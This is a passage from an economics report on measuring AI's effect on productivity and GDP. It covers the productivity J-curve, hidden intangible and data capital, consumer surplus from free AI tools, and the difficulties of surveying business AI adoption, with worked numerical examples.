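Brookings also lists prompt libraries and internal evaluation systems among the AI assets that accounting rules mostly treat as running costs. The US accounts probably capture some of this work anyway, because BEA estimates the value of the software that firms write for themselves from the pay of four occupations, including software developers and quality assurance analysts (Santiago Calderón and Rassier, 2022, *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*). If developers build an evaluation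 system, part of their pay counts as investment however the firm books it, but the pay of the claims experts who write the test cases and grade the answers does not.

### Why measured productivity dips and then overshoots

When statisticians leave out an asset, they miss some of a firm's output while the firm is building the asset, and one of the firm's inputs once the asset is in use. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this produces a regular pattern when a general purpose technology such as electricity, computers or AI arrives. Measured productivity is at first lower than true productivity and later higher, so the error traces a J shape over time.

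The formula follows from growth accounting. True output is recorded output plus the hidden assets that staff are building. True inputs are the recorded inputs plus the services of hidden assets built earlier. Correcting TFP growth therefore means adding the missing output and subtracting the missing input:

**true TFP growth ≈ measured TFP growth + (hidden investment as a share of output × its growth) − (income from hidden capital as a share of output × growth of hidden capital)**

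A made-up firm has 100 employees and no other inputs. Each employee produces one unit of output a year. In years 2 and 3, the firm moves ten employees from their normal work to reorganising the business around AI. Each year of reorganisation reduces that year's output by 10 units, then adds 2.5 units a year for five years.

| Year | Recorded output | Hidden investment | Services of hidden capital | Measured productivity | True productivity |
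|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 92.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 4 to 7 | 105 | 0 | 5 | 105 | 100 |
| 8 | 102.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In year 3, for example, true output is 92.5 + 10 = 102.5 and true inputs are 100 + 2.5 = 102.5, so true productivity hasn't changed. Over the whole period the firm loses 17.5 units of recorded output and gains 22.5, and the difference of 5 units is its return for waiting.

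The formula gives the same answer. In year 4 recorded output rises 13.5 percent, from 92.5 to 105. Hidden investment drops by 10 units, which subtracts 10.8 percentage points, and the services of hidden capital rise by 2.5 units, which subtracts another 2.7. That leaves true TFP growth of zero.

In year 3, measured productivity is still too low, but its growth rate of 2.8 percent is already too high. A country could therefore report healthy productivity growth while still understating its productivity level.

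If the firm in the example kept replacing its hidden assets as they expired, both terms of the correction would eventually be zero. In a growing economy, a small error remains. When hidden investment and hidden capital grow at the same rate, the formula reduces to the one Byrne and colleagues used for mispriced equipment, and measured TFP growth is slightly too *high* if the income from hidden capital exceeds new investment in it.

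### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden assets from firms' stock market values. If a firm with an extra $1 of recorded R&D is worth $3 more to investors, the other $2 may be the value of unrecorded assets that accompany the research. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found that each dollar of R&D capital was associated with about two to three dollars of market value. Correcting for the unrecorded assets hardly changed TFP, because American firms had invested steadily in R&D for decades, so the missing output and the missing input roughly cancelled out.

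The correction for software was much larger, but the evidence for it was weaker. The researchers had no comparable data on individual firms' software, so they assumed that each dollar of software was associated with $10 of market value, based on a 2002 estimate of about $12 with a standard error of $4. In the published version, correcting for software and computer hardware puts the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official figure. The correction depends on how far the assumed value exceeds one dollar. Assuming $2 instead of $10 reduces that excess from $9 to $1, and the correction falls to a little under 2 percent.

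Even the large correction doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004. In the 2018 version, measured TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2005–17, while corrected growth fell by 1.68 points because hidden investment had also been growing quickly during the boom.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries over 2006–2020. It estimates that the understatement of US TFP growth peaked at 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mostly because of software. The software error stayed below 0.4 percentage points in most years for Germany and the United Kingdom, and was close to zero for France and Japan.

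Two features of the study weaken it as a test. First, the US estimates show understatement in almost every year, so they include the dip of the J-curve but not the later rise. Second, in some countries investors appeared to value software or R&D at less than it had cost. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that assuming no hidden investment in these cases would not have changed their conclusions. Under either procedure, the method can detect hidden assets but not wasted spending.

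### What happened in factories that adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first after firms introduced AI, then rose in the medium term. The firms also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers, which suggests they were changing how they produced things.

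McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to adjustment costs and "not just mismeasurement". The formula should correct for output a plant loses while its engineers work out a better process, because that work builds an asset that statisticians miss. Output lost because a badly tuned system keeps stopping the line, with nobody learning anything from it, is a real loss and needs no correction. Plant data on output and employment don't separate the two kinds of loss.

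Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but that average is higher than it would be if it included all early adopters. The data also predate the spread of generative AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 percent of plants reported any use of AI in 2021. Plants' earlier productivity did not predict whether they used AI, which makes it less likely that the dip appeared only because struggling plants adopted it.

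Gains also seem to build slowly in the wider economy. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* measures AI investment at US public companies by their employment of people with AI skills. At companies where this investment was one standard deviation higher, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in 2018–2024, and the gains built up over several years. The delay fits a J-curve, though well-run companies may both hire AI specialists and grow faster for other reasons.

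In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) look at the economy as a whole and treat AI partly as a way to produce intangible capital more cheaply. They estimate that software and software R&D contributed half of the 2 percent average annual growth in US labour productivity. A longer summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gives the period as 2017–2024 and also attributes to software half of the 1.2-point rise in the growth rate since 2012–2017.

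Software therefore contributes about one percentage point of growth a year, but that figure includes payroll programs and video games as well as AI. To estimate AI's contribution, Bontadini and colleagues make assumptions based on recent investment trends. Their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe. These are projections, not measurements of what AI has already added.

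### What the new international rules change

The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the United Nations' rulebook for GDP, treats data inconsistently. If a firm buys a database, the whole price counts as investment, including the value of the information in it. If the firm builds the same database itself, statisticians include the cost of putting the data into the right format but not the cost of collecting them. According to Santiago Calderón and Rassier, the experts preparing that edition worried that including the information would "open the door to the capitalization of knowledge".

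The 2025 edition treats data that firms produce for their own use as an asset if they use the data for more than a year, and it recommends valuing the data by the sum of their production costs. This change raises GDP, but the edition's separate category for AI software does not, because software was already recorded as investment. Spending on staff training and reorganising work is still recorded as a running cost, so much of the J-curve remains under the new rules.

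The BEA plans to capitalise data in its next comprehensive update of GDP, in 2028 (BEA, 2026). Many other countries are aiming for 2029 or 2030. Until they have all switched, differences in GDP between countries will partly reflect differences in accounting rules.

### How much capitalising data would change

BEA has already tried recording data as an investment. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimated firms' investment in their own data since 1997, and Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, added these estimates to the US productivity accounts for 2002–2024. The estimates include the cost of planning, recording, organising and storing data, but not of analysing them.

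| Contribution to annual US growth, percentage points | Without data | With data |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.964 | 1.076 |
| of which data | 0 | 0.153 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| **GDP growth** | **2.203** | **2.275** |

With the correction, GDP grows 0.07 points a year faster, which adds up to about 1.6 percent over 22 years. TFP growth falls by 0.02 points, because adding the missing input lowers it slightly more than adding the missing output raises it. Some of the growth that had looked like a gain in efficiency came from firms accumulating data. For the economy as a whole, data were therefore not in the dip of a J-curve over this period. If they had been, the correction would have raised TFP growth.

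TFP growth fell most in industries such as oil and gas extraction and computer systems design, and rose in others, including legal services and education. If data count as information technology, the contribution of IT capital to growth rises by about a third.

### When an asset costs almost nothing to make

All of these results depend on valuing data at cost. Santiago Calderón and Rassier describe a method in which statisticians take the pay of each occupation, estimate from job advertisements how much of its working time goes into data, and add a markup for benefits, equipment and other costs. Suppose an insurer employs 100 records clerks at $60,000 each, and they spend half their time building data sets. Their pay for that work is $3 million, and a markup that doubles it brings the insurer's investment in data to $6 million.

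Now AI takes over most of the sorting, and the clerks spend only a tenth of their time on it. Recorded investment falls to $1.2 million, even if the insurer ends up with the same data sets.

The $1.2 million is a fair measure of the cost, apart from any extra spending on AI that the fixed markup misses. But if the price index for data follows wages, statisticians will find no fall in price and report that real investment has dropped by 80 percent. To get the right answer, they would need an index showing that the same data set now costs a fifth as much. Brookings makes a similar point about AI models that firms keep improving. If fine-tuning doubles what a model can do while its recorded cost stays flat, measured real investment will be too low.

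Coyle and Poquiz see a broader problem with AI-generated films, designs and software, which people can now produce at almost no extra cost. Using market prices instead of costs raises other difficulties, since a song, for example, has no standard unit. Valuing training data is also circular, because the data are worth more when the models trained on them get better. Coyle and Poquiz suggest experiments that vary the training data and measure the effect on a model's performance. They also think that data exchanges, which countries including China and the UK are trying out, may eventually supply market prices.

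Cost can also overstate value. If the insurer spends $6 million organising records that nobody uses, the accounts will show $6 million of investment. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, avoid this by measuring a firm's data by how well the firm forecasts its own revenue, reasoning that better data should produce better forecasts. They put the total value of data at about 1.5 percent of GDP. Santiago Calderón and Rassier's cost-based estimate of data investment averaged 1.0 percent of business value added in 2002–2021. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are of similar size, and neither suggests that data alone account for a large unrecorded part of the economy.

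### How fast does an AI asset lose its value?

Capital stocks also depend on depreciation. A trained model loses value when a better one appears, even though it doesn't wear out. Few firms sell their trained models second-hand, so statisticians can't observe how quickly that value falls.

The assumed depreciation rate has a large effect on measured capital. If a firm invests $100 a year in AI and the assets lose 33 percent of their value annually, the rate that Bounfour and colleagues use for software subscriptions, it has $212 of capital after the third year's investment. If the assets lose 80 percent a year, it has $124. Fast depreciation also shortens the J-curve, because the stock soon stops growing unless investment keeps rising, so the gap between the two terms in the formula closes quickly.

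Data counts as an asset if it is used in production for more than a year. Under the same rule, the cost of training a model that its developer replaces after eight months would be a running cost, and GDP would be lower than if the model had stayed in service for another five months. But the research, training data and software behind the model last longer, and the developer may well reuse them in the next one. Statisticians will probably have to separate these lasting parts from the individual model, or treat a series of models as one asset that the developer keeps renewing.

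### Is it a J-curve or a technology that isn't paying off?

A J-curve and a failed technology look the same at first. If the reorganisation in the earlier example had achieved nothing, recorded output would still have been 90 in year 2. It would have stayed at 90 in year 3 and returned to 100 in year 4, but never reached 105. The firm's productivity would really have fallen, and adding 10 units of hidden investment to its output would have been a mistake.

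So neither a dip in measured productivity nor a high share price is evidence for the J-curve. Investors may expect profits that never arrive, or they may be paying for a monopoly rather than better ways of working. In the 2018 estimates, the market value associated with each dollar of R&D rose and fell with share prices in general. If AI shares are overpriced, the same method will count the excess as hidden capital and produce a productivity estimate above the measured figure.

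Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether hidden AI investment could be large enough to explain slow US growth. They put 2017 growth 0.55 percentage points below its earlier pace, equal to $107 billion of output. They calculated that AI could account for this if firms made hidden investments worth 2.7 to 4.1 times the $26 billion to $39 billion they visibly spent on it. But hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year to keep measured growth 0.55 points lower, because a constant amount lowers the level of measured output rather than its growth rate.

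Labour earns roughly 60 percent of income, so each additional 1 percent of working time that firms move into unrecorded projects lowers recorded output by about 0.6 percent. To make growth look 0.6 percentage points too low for five years running, firms would have to move another 1 percent each year. By the fifth year, 5 percent of all work, or an average of two hours in a forty-hour week, would go into building unrecorded assets. Firms would have to move even more if the early projects had begun to pay off. A shift of that size is possible, but a survey of how people spend their working time should be able to detect it.

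The theory also needs a deadline for the gains to appear, because otherwise researchers could explain away any amount of disappointing data by waiting longer. If a firm has to redesign a process after five years, the gains from that process must arrive within those five years. Recent US labour productivity growth of about 2 percent doesn't show whether the theory is right, because it has several possible explanations. Firms could be collecting the returns on software they built in the 2010s, true growth could be even higher than measured while firms reorganise around AI, or AI could have little to do with it.

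A better test would follow every firm that starts using AI, including those that give up or close, and record how many hours its staff spend on training and redesign. If this work builds an asset, firms that put in more hours should see a deeper dip in measured productivity and then a larger rise than firms that bought the same tools and changed little. If no larger rise follows, the hours were a running cost. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, found that intangibles distort measured TFP growth most in small, young firms with little physical capital, so a sample limited to large listed companies could miss much of the effect.

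## What happens to gains from free tools, saved time and avoided purchases?

GDP leaves out the benefits of free AI tools, and it falls when people use them instead of paying someone, such as a lawyer. When AI saves time at work, the gain may turn into extra output or shorter hours, or it may not appear in the statistics.

### How much would people want for giving up AI?

Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would pay for something and what they do pay. For a free chatbot, that is its entire value to the user. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated this value by asking US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve showing what share of users would keep AI at each amount, and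 took the area under it, up to $500, as the average value.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| **Consumer surplus per year** | **$116 billion** | **$172 billion** |

Nguyen estimates in *What is generative AI worth?* that the surplus was $183 billion in July 2026. It had grown since March because there were more users, although the average value per user fell slightly.

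These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. Half would give up AI for less than $12 a month, and if everyone valued it at the median, the March total would be $16 billion. The $500 limit also matters a lot. The curve implied by the published average and median gives about $105 billion with a limit of $250 and about $280 billion with a limit of $1,000. Without a limit, the average would be infinite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, but the curve implies a share of about 17 percent, so the curve seems to overstate how many people value AI very highly.

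The growth in surplus between the first two surveys is also uncertain. For July 2025, the researchers assumed that 48 percent of adults used generative AI, a figure from early 2025. The same source's figure for August 2025 was 55 percent. Using the later figure raises the 2025 surplus to $133 billion and cuts its growth by March 2026 from 48 to 29 percent.

The offers were also hypothetical. In the experiments that Brynjolfsson (2025) describes for other digital products, participants risked losing access, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. And almost half of the AI users surveyed in March used AI for work. If a freelancer wants $200 to give up AI because it helps her earn more, part of that $200 is already in GDP. But respondents may have forgotten embedded AI, such as summaries in search results, which would make the estimate too low.

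About a quarter of respondents to the March US survey had access to a paid subscription. Coyle and Poquiz cite 15.5 million subscribers among ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users worldwide in 2025, or just under 4 percent. These shares aren't directly comparable because the survey covers every AI tool and may include subscriptions paid for by employers.

### From surplus to GDP-B

GDP-B, a measure developed by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, adds the benefits of new and free products to GDP. For the period before a product existed, they assign it a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. When a free product launches, its price therefore falls from that level to zero, and this large price cut raises real consumption.

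Only an increase in surplus adds to growth. Hulten and Nakamura (2021), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, give the example of Facebook, which one study valued at $506 per user, or about $100 billion for the United States. That study found that Facebook added only 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth, because the $100 billion had built up over many years. The surplus from AI rose from $116 billion to $183 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, an increase equal to about 0.2 percent of US GDP. This is more than Facebook's yearly contribution, but less than half the figure if the whole $183 billion were counted as new.

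Hulten and Nakamura also warn against adding up separate estimates for different products. Someone who names a price for giving up her chatbot assumes that she can still use a search engine, and when she names a price for the search engine, she assumes that she still has the chatbot. She could therefore require more than the two amounts combined to give up both.

### When a purchase disappears

AI can also replace something people used to pay for. In *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, Hulten and Nakamura (2017) call this output-saving technical change, because people can be just as well off with less output. Ordinary technical change, which TFP growth is meant to measure, lets firms produce the same output with fewer inputs.

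Suppose a household spends $1,000, including $400 for a lawyer to draft a contract. It then drafts an equally good contract with a free chatbot. The last row shows expanded GDP, Hulten and Nakamura's term for GDP plus what people would be willing to pay for such gains.

| Dollars | Before AI | With AI, $400 not spent | With AI, $400 spent on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the lawyer | 400 | 0 | 0 |
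| Other spending | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **GDP** | **1,000** | **600** | **1,000** |
| Value of the free contract | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| **Expanded GDP** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,400** |

Suppose a household uses a free AI tool to draft a contract instead of paying a lawyer $400. GDP initially falls by $400, although the household has both the contract and the $400. The lawyer loses $400 of income but has the afternoon free. GDP returns to its earlier level when the household spends the money on something else, such as home repairs, and someone is available to do the work. GDP is then the same as before, even though the country has the repairs as well as the contract.

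If the lawyer had used the chatbot himself and cut his price to $50, the real output of legal services, measured with an accurate price index, would not have changed. So the effect on real GDP depends on whether the lawyer or the client uses the AI.

The gain is probably less than $400, because the household has to do some of the work. In *Discussant Comments*, his response to the 2017 paper, Moulton (2017) suggested modeling households as combining purchases with their own time. If the household spends three hours on the contract and values its time at $20 an hour, the gain is $340. Moulton also doubted whether price and quantity data could reveal the size of output-saving change, since the information behind it has no price.

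### "Dark output"

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that such cases could eventually make up most of the economy. The research firm uses "dark output" for value created with AI that economic statistics miss or badly distort. The term covers work that AI takes over from people and new work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

In one of its examples, a firm stops buying a $10,000 human resources (HR) service and does the work in-house with $10 of AI. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. This is wrong for a business, because the service was an intermediate input. Suppose the firm sells $50,000 of products to households, and neither the HR provider nor the AI provider buys any inputs:

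| Dollars | HR service bought | HR done in-house with AI |
|---|---|---|
| HR provider's value added | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI provider's value added | 0 | 10 |
| Firm's output | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Firm's intermediate inputs | 10,000 | 10 |
| Firm's value added | 40,000 | 49,990 |
| **GDP** | **50,000** | **50,000** |

The $9,990 becomes profit for the firm. If the firm later cuts its prices, nominal GDP falls, but real GDP doesn't, provided the price index records the cut. SemiAnalysis's conclusion would hold if the buyer were a household, like the household with the contract.

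SemiAnalysis has a stronger argument about prices. It notes that the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and that AI can now draft one for about 50 cents. Statisticians could record even this drop if they kept pricing the same will. But if people stop buying simple wills from lawyers, only the more expensive work remains in the price survey, and the fall to 50 cents never appears in the index.

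For new work, SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review whose cost drops from $2,000 to $2, so people run one before every project. These reviews have some value, but valuing each at $2,000 would repeat the mistake that produced the $31 trillion figure for AI GDP, because hardly anyone would have bought them at that price.

SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could take over or substantially assist. SemiAnalysis does not estimate the size of dark output, and it says the figure should not be read as missing output. Most of the evidence it has collected is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

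### Where does a saved hour go?

Suppose an employee handles 40 insurance claims in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the time per claim by 10 percent, she has four hours to spare.

| What she does with the four hours | Claims | Recorded hours | Change in claims per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles more claims | 44.4 | 40 | +11% |
| Goes home earlier | 40 | 36 | +11% |
| Works at a slower pace | 40 | 40 | None |

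Measured productivity rises by the same amount in the first two cases, but output rises only in the first. In the third, she gains some leisure at work, but statisticians count it as working time, so measured productivity does not change. It also would not change if she spent the four hours writing clearer letters to customers, unless statisticians adjusted for the better service.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, analyzed a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average. The survey also asked them to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. Time saved and change in output were almost uncorrelated (0.008), and Suh and Oh concluded that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job.

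The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A worker who fills the spare time with more of the same task may report higher output but no time saved, while a colleague who takes longer breaks may report time saved but no higher output. AI has helped both, but their answers lower the correlation. More than a third of users also said their output had fallen, so some may have misunderstood the question. Taken at face value, the results do rule out workers turning all the saved time into output. Based on the standard error, saving 1 percent of working time is associated with a change in output of between −0.3 and +0.3 percent, whereas full use of that time would raise output by about 1 percent. But errors in people's estimates of their own time savings would pull this result towards zero.

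Those mistakes could be large. Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reports that a Bank of Korea study published in June 2026 put the time saved by AI at 1.5 hours a week. *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026) reports an average of 8.4 hours from a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry poll of 3,000 workers in January 2026. The Bank of Korea study also found no correlation between time saved and output. Co-author Oh told The Asia Business Daily in *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* that AI had made individual tasks more efficient but had not yet led to better workflows. If he is right, some of the missing output may still appear as firms reorganise.

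Time saved at home can't raise GDP directly, because GDP doesn't count unpaid housework and errands. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households in 2021–2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers compared households whose browsing before its release made them more or less likely to find it useful. They estimate that adoption raised online leisure to about 4.5 times its previous level, while time spent on productive tasks such as job searches didn't change.

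Blank and colleagues infer from this that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. They did not observe how much people got done, so the figure depends on a model of how households divide their time. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the increase in computer leisure may have replaced time spent on those.

AI may affect free time differently at work. Blank and colleagues cite a study that found people in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours and had less leisure.

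### Public services valued by their inputs

Statisticians often value public services by what they cost to provide, mainly staff pay. Suppose a passport office pays its staff $6 million a year and issues 200,000 passports. With AI, the same staff issue 240,000, but recorded output is still $6 million. If the office instead keeps issuing 200,000 with a sixth fewer staff, recorded output falls to $5 million plus the cost of the AI. Recorded productivity cannot rise in either case, because output is measured by the cost of the inputs.

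Counting passports would solve the problem for this office, but counting treatments or lessons is less helpful because their quality varies so much. Hulten and Nakamura's 2021 chapter cites research on US heart attack patients. Between 2001 and 2014, the share who died within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk, fell by 39 percent, while spending per patient fell by 1 percent. A measure based on survival would show a large gain where one based on cost would show almost no change. Researchers would still have to work out how much of that gain was due to AI or any other particular technology.

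### Costs without a price

A measure that adds AI's free benefits to GDP should also subtract its unpriced costs. Brookings lists security risks, lost privacy and harm to the creators whose work AI companies use for training. It cites a finding that companies with serious security weaknesses earned stock returns about 0.33 percentage points a month lower than safer companies. That figure covers all such weaknesses, and nobody knows how much AI adds to them.

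Some harm raises GDP. If criminals use AI to steal a family's data and the family pays $100 for identity protection, consumption goes up by $100, though the family is no better off than before the theft.

Harm to creators is easy to count twice. If households use AI-generated pictures instead of paying an illustrator $1,000 in commissions, GDP already falls by $1,000, and the households save the same amount. The additional loss, which nobody has priced, is the work that she and others no longer produce because it doesn't pay.

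Losses of this kind can also inflate the estimates of consumer surplus. Blank and colleagues cite studies that found falling use of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and of Wikipedia articles similar to chatbot output. If such sites decline, people will want more money to give up AI, partly because the alternatives have got worse.

Many economists would reply that none of this belongs in GDP, which was never meant to measure welfare. Hulten and Nakamura agree that GDP measures the use of resources, and want to show the effects on welfare separately. By that standard, GDP should fall when a household stops paying its lawyer, but the fall doesn't mean the household is worse off. The same argument justifies leaving out the gains from free chatbots and time saved at home. It doesn't justify leaving out the passport office's gains, because public services are part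 of GDP and an office that issues 40,000 more passports has produced more.

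## Can surveys and usage records show who uses AI inside other products?

Economists can credit AI with a gain in output only if they know who uses it and how much. Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Much of that range comes from differences in the survey questions. All the surveys are also limited because people can report only the AI they know about.

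### What counts as using AI?

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in two surveys. The Annual Business Survey (ABS) is detailed but slow. It includes AI questions only in some years, and the answers for 2020–2022 came out in autumn 2024. For the much faster Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the bureau asks about 200,000 firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Answering is voluntary, and the number of replies in late 2025 was about 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Nine in ten firms don't answer, so the results could be well off if AI users are more or less willing to reply than others.

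The share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 and 25.0 percent by 1 November. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied, reproduces these figures from the bureau's data.

Older BTOS figures are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

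The change also affected how industries compare. Allen reports that the rate rose by 7.5 percentage points (159 percent) in manufacturing and by 10.6 points (47 percent) in professional services. These figures imply that professional services firms went from being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use to less than three times as likely.

In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", a term the form defines as the new name for AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the full wording, which also gives different examples from the version announced in December 2025. The share answering yes fell only slightly, from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, in the first survey with the new name.

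### One economy, three answers

Suppose an economy has ten firms. An insurer employs 910 people, 300 of whom use AI. The other nine firms employ ten people each and don't use it.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | 910 of 1,000, or 91% |
| What share of workers use AI themselves? | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |

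US jobs are also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but provide 56 percent of the jobs. They are also more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of six BTOS rounds up to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of them used it, compared with 21 to 24 percent in the size groups below 50 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

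The highest estimate, 78 percent, comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives in November 2025 and is also weighted by employment. If weighting raises the BTOS figure from 18 to 32 percent, it accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, though Allen thinks that firm size explains a considerable share of the gap. The 78 percent also includes technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles, and the figure for large language models alone was 54 percent. Executives may also know more about their firm's technology than the employee who fills in a Census form, or they may feel pressure to say that the firm uses AI.

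Estimates from surveys of workers vary too. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, found that 41 percent of the US workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. Pew Research found that 21 percent of workers used AI in 2025. Gallup defines AI more broadly, as algorithms that do what people normally do. In the last quarter of 2025, nearly 26 percent of Gallup's respondents used AI daily or frequently during the week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year, according to a Brookings publication whose corresponding author also works at Gallup.

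### Firms that don't know

Highfill and Samuels combined several rounds of the two Census surveys. For 2018, 6.7 percent of companies said they didn't know whether they used AI. For 2022, the figure was 24.6 percent, nearly five times the share that said they used it. The last column below leaves out the companies that didn't know.

| Percent of US companies | Used AI | Did not | Don't know | Users among those who knew |
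|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (ABS) | 3.4 | 89.9 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 2021 (ABS) | 4.8 | 95.2 | Not an option | 4.8 |
| 2022 (ABS) | 5.2 | 70.2 | 24.6 | 6.9 |
| 2023 (BTOS) | 4.4 | 81.2 | 14.4 | 5.1 |

Embedded AI is a likely cause. The ABS form describes AI as a branch of computer science "devoted to making machines intelligent", and a longer definition at the end gives sales forecasting as an example. A shopkeeper whose till software predicts demand should therefore answer yes, but she would know to do so only if she read to the end of the form and knew how the software makes its predictions.

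Some of the increase may be due to changes in the survey form. For 2018, companies that used AI could describe their use as low, moderate or high. For 2022, they had to choose between options such as "not applicable" and "applicable, but did not test or use", which required them to have some idea of what AI could do for them. Some respondents may also know what AI is but not what their colleagues do with it.

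If every company that didn't know was really a user, the rate for 2022 would be 29.8 percent instead of 5.2. The true rate could be even higher, because some companies that answered no were probably wrong. A company that has never bought an AI product may still have an email provider that filters spam with machine learning.

Highfill and Samuels suggest the Census Bureau could remove the "don't know" option, as it did for 2021. Respondents would then have to guess or skip the question, and the statistics would no longer show how many were unsure. It might work better to ask firms what software they use, since they are more likely to know that, and let statisticians find out which products contain AI.

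Some businesses still don't know whether they use AI. The "don't know" share in BTOS was 10 to 11 percent in late 2025 and 13.9 percent after the Census Bureau changed the survey's name for AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The article reports that nobody has established a link between the increase and the new name.

It may also distort the ranking of industries, which matters for studies that compare heavy and light users of AI. In the ABS, finance and insurance was among the top quarter of sectors for 2018 but not for 2022. By late 2025 it was near the top again, with about 30 percent of firms in BTOS and 63 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey reporting use. Banks probably kept using AI in between but may have become less sure which of their systems counted as AI, although the published figures can't confirm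 this.

Coyle and Poquiz compared two surveys of UK firms. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 20 percent of firms were using or testing AI, and 60 percent said it was not applicable to them. In a 2024 survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the figures were 19 and 51 percent. Coyle and Poquiz counted every response equally, so the figures describe the firms that answered rather than UK businesses as a whole. The similar results for AI use are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because a firm that doesn't notice the AI in its office software will leave it out of both surveys.

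### Using AI once and using it all day

A firm can truthfully answer yes to the BTOS question whether one employee asked a chatbot one question or the firm uses a model to settle every claim it receives. A gain in output depends on both the share of firms that use AI at all, which economists call the extensive margin, and how much those firms use it, which they call the intensive margin.

The available figures suggest most use was still light in late 2025. Of the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI in their jobs, fewer than a third had used it every day of the previous week. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a BTOS supplement, 10 percent of the firms that used AI said it had taken over tasks from workers, and 71 percent of those said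 it had taken over only a small number.

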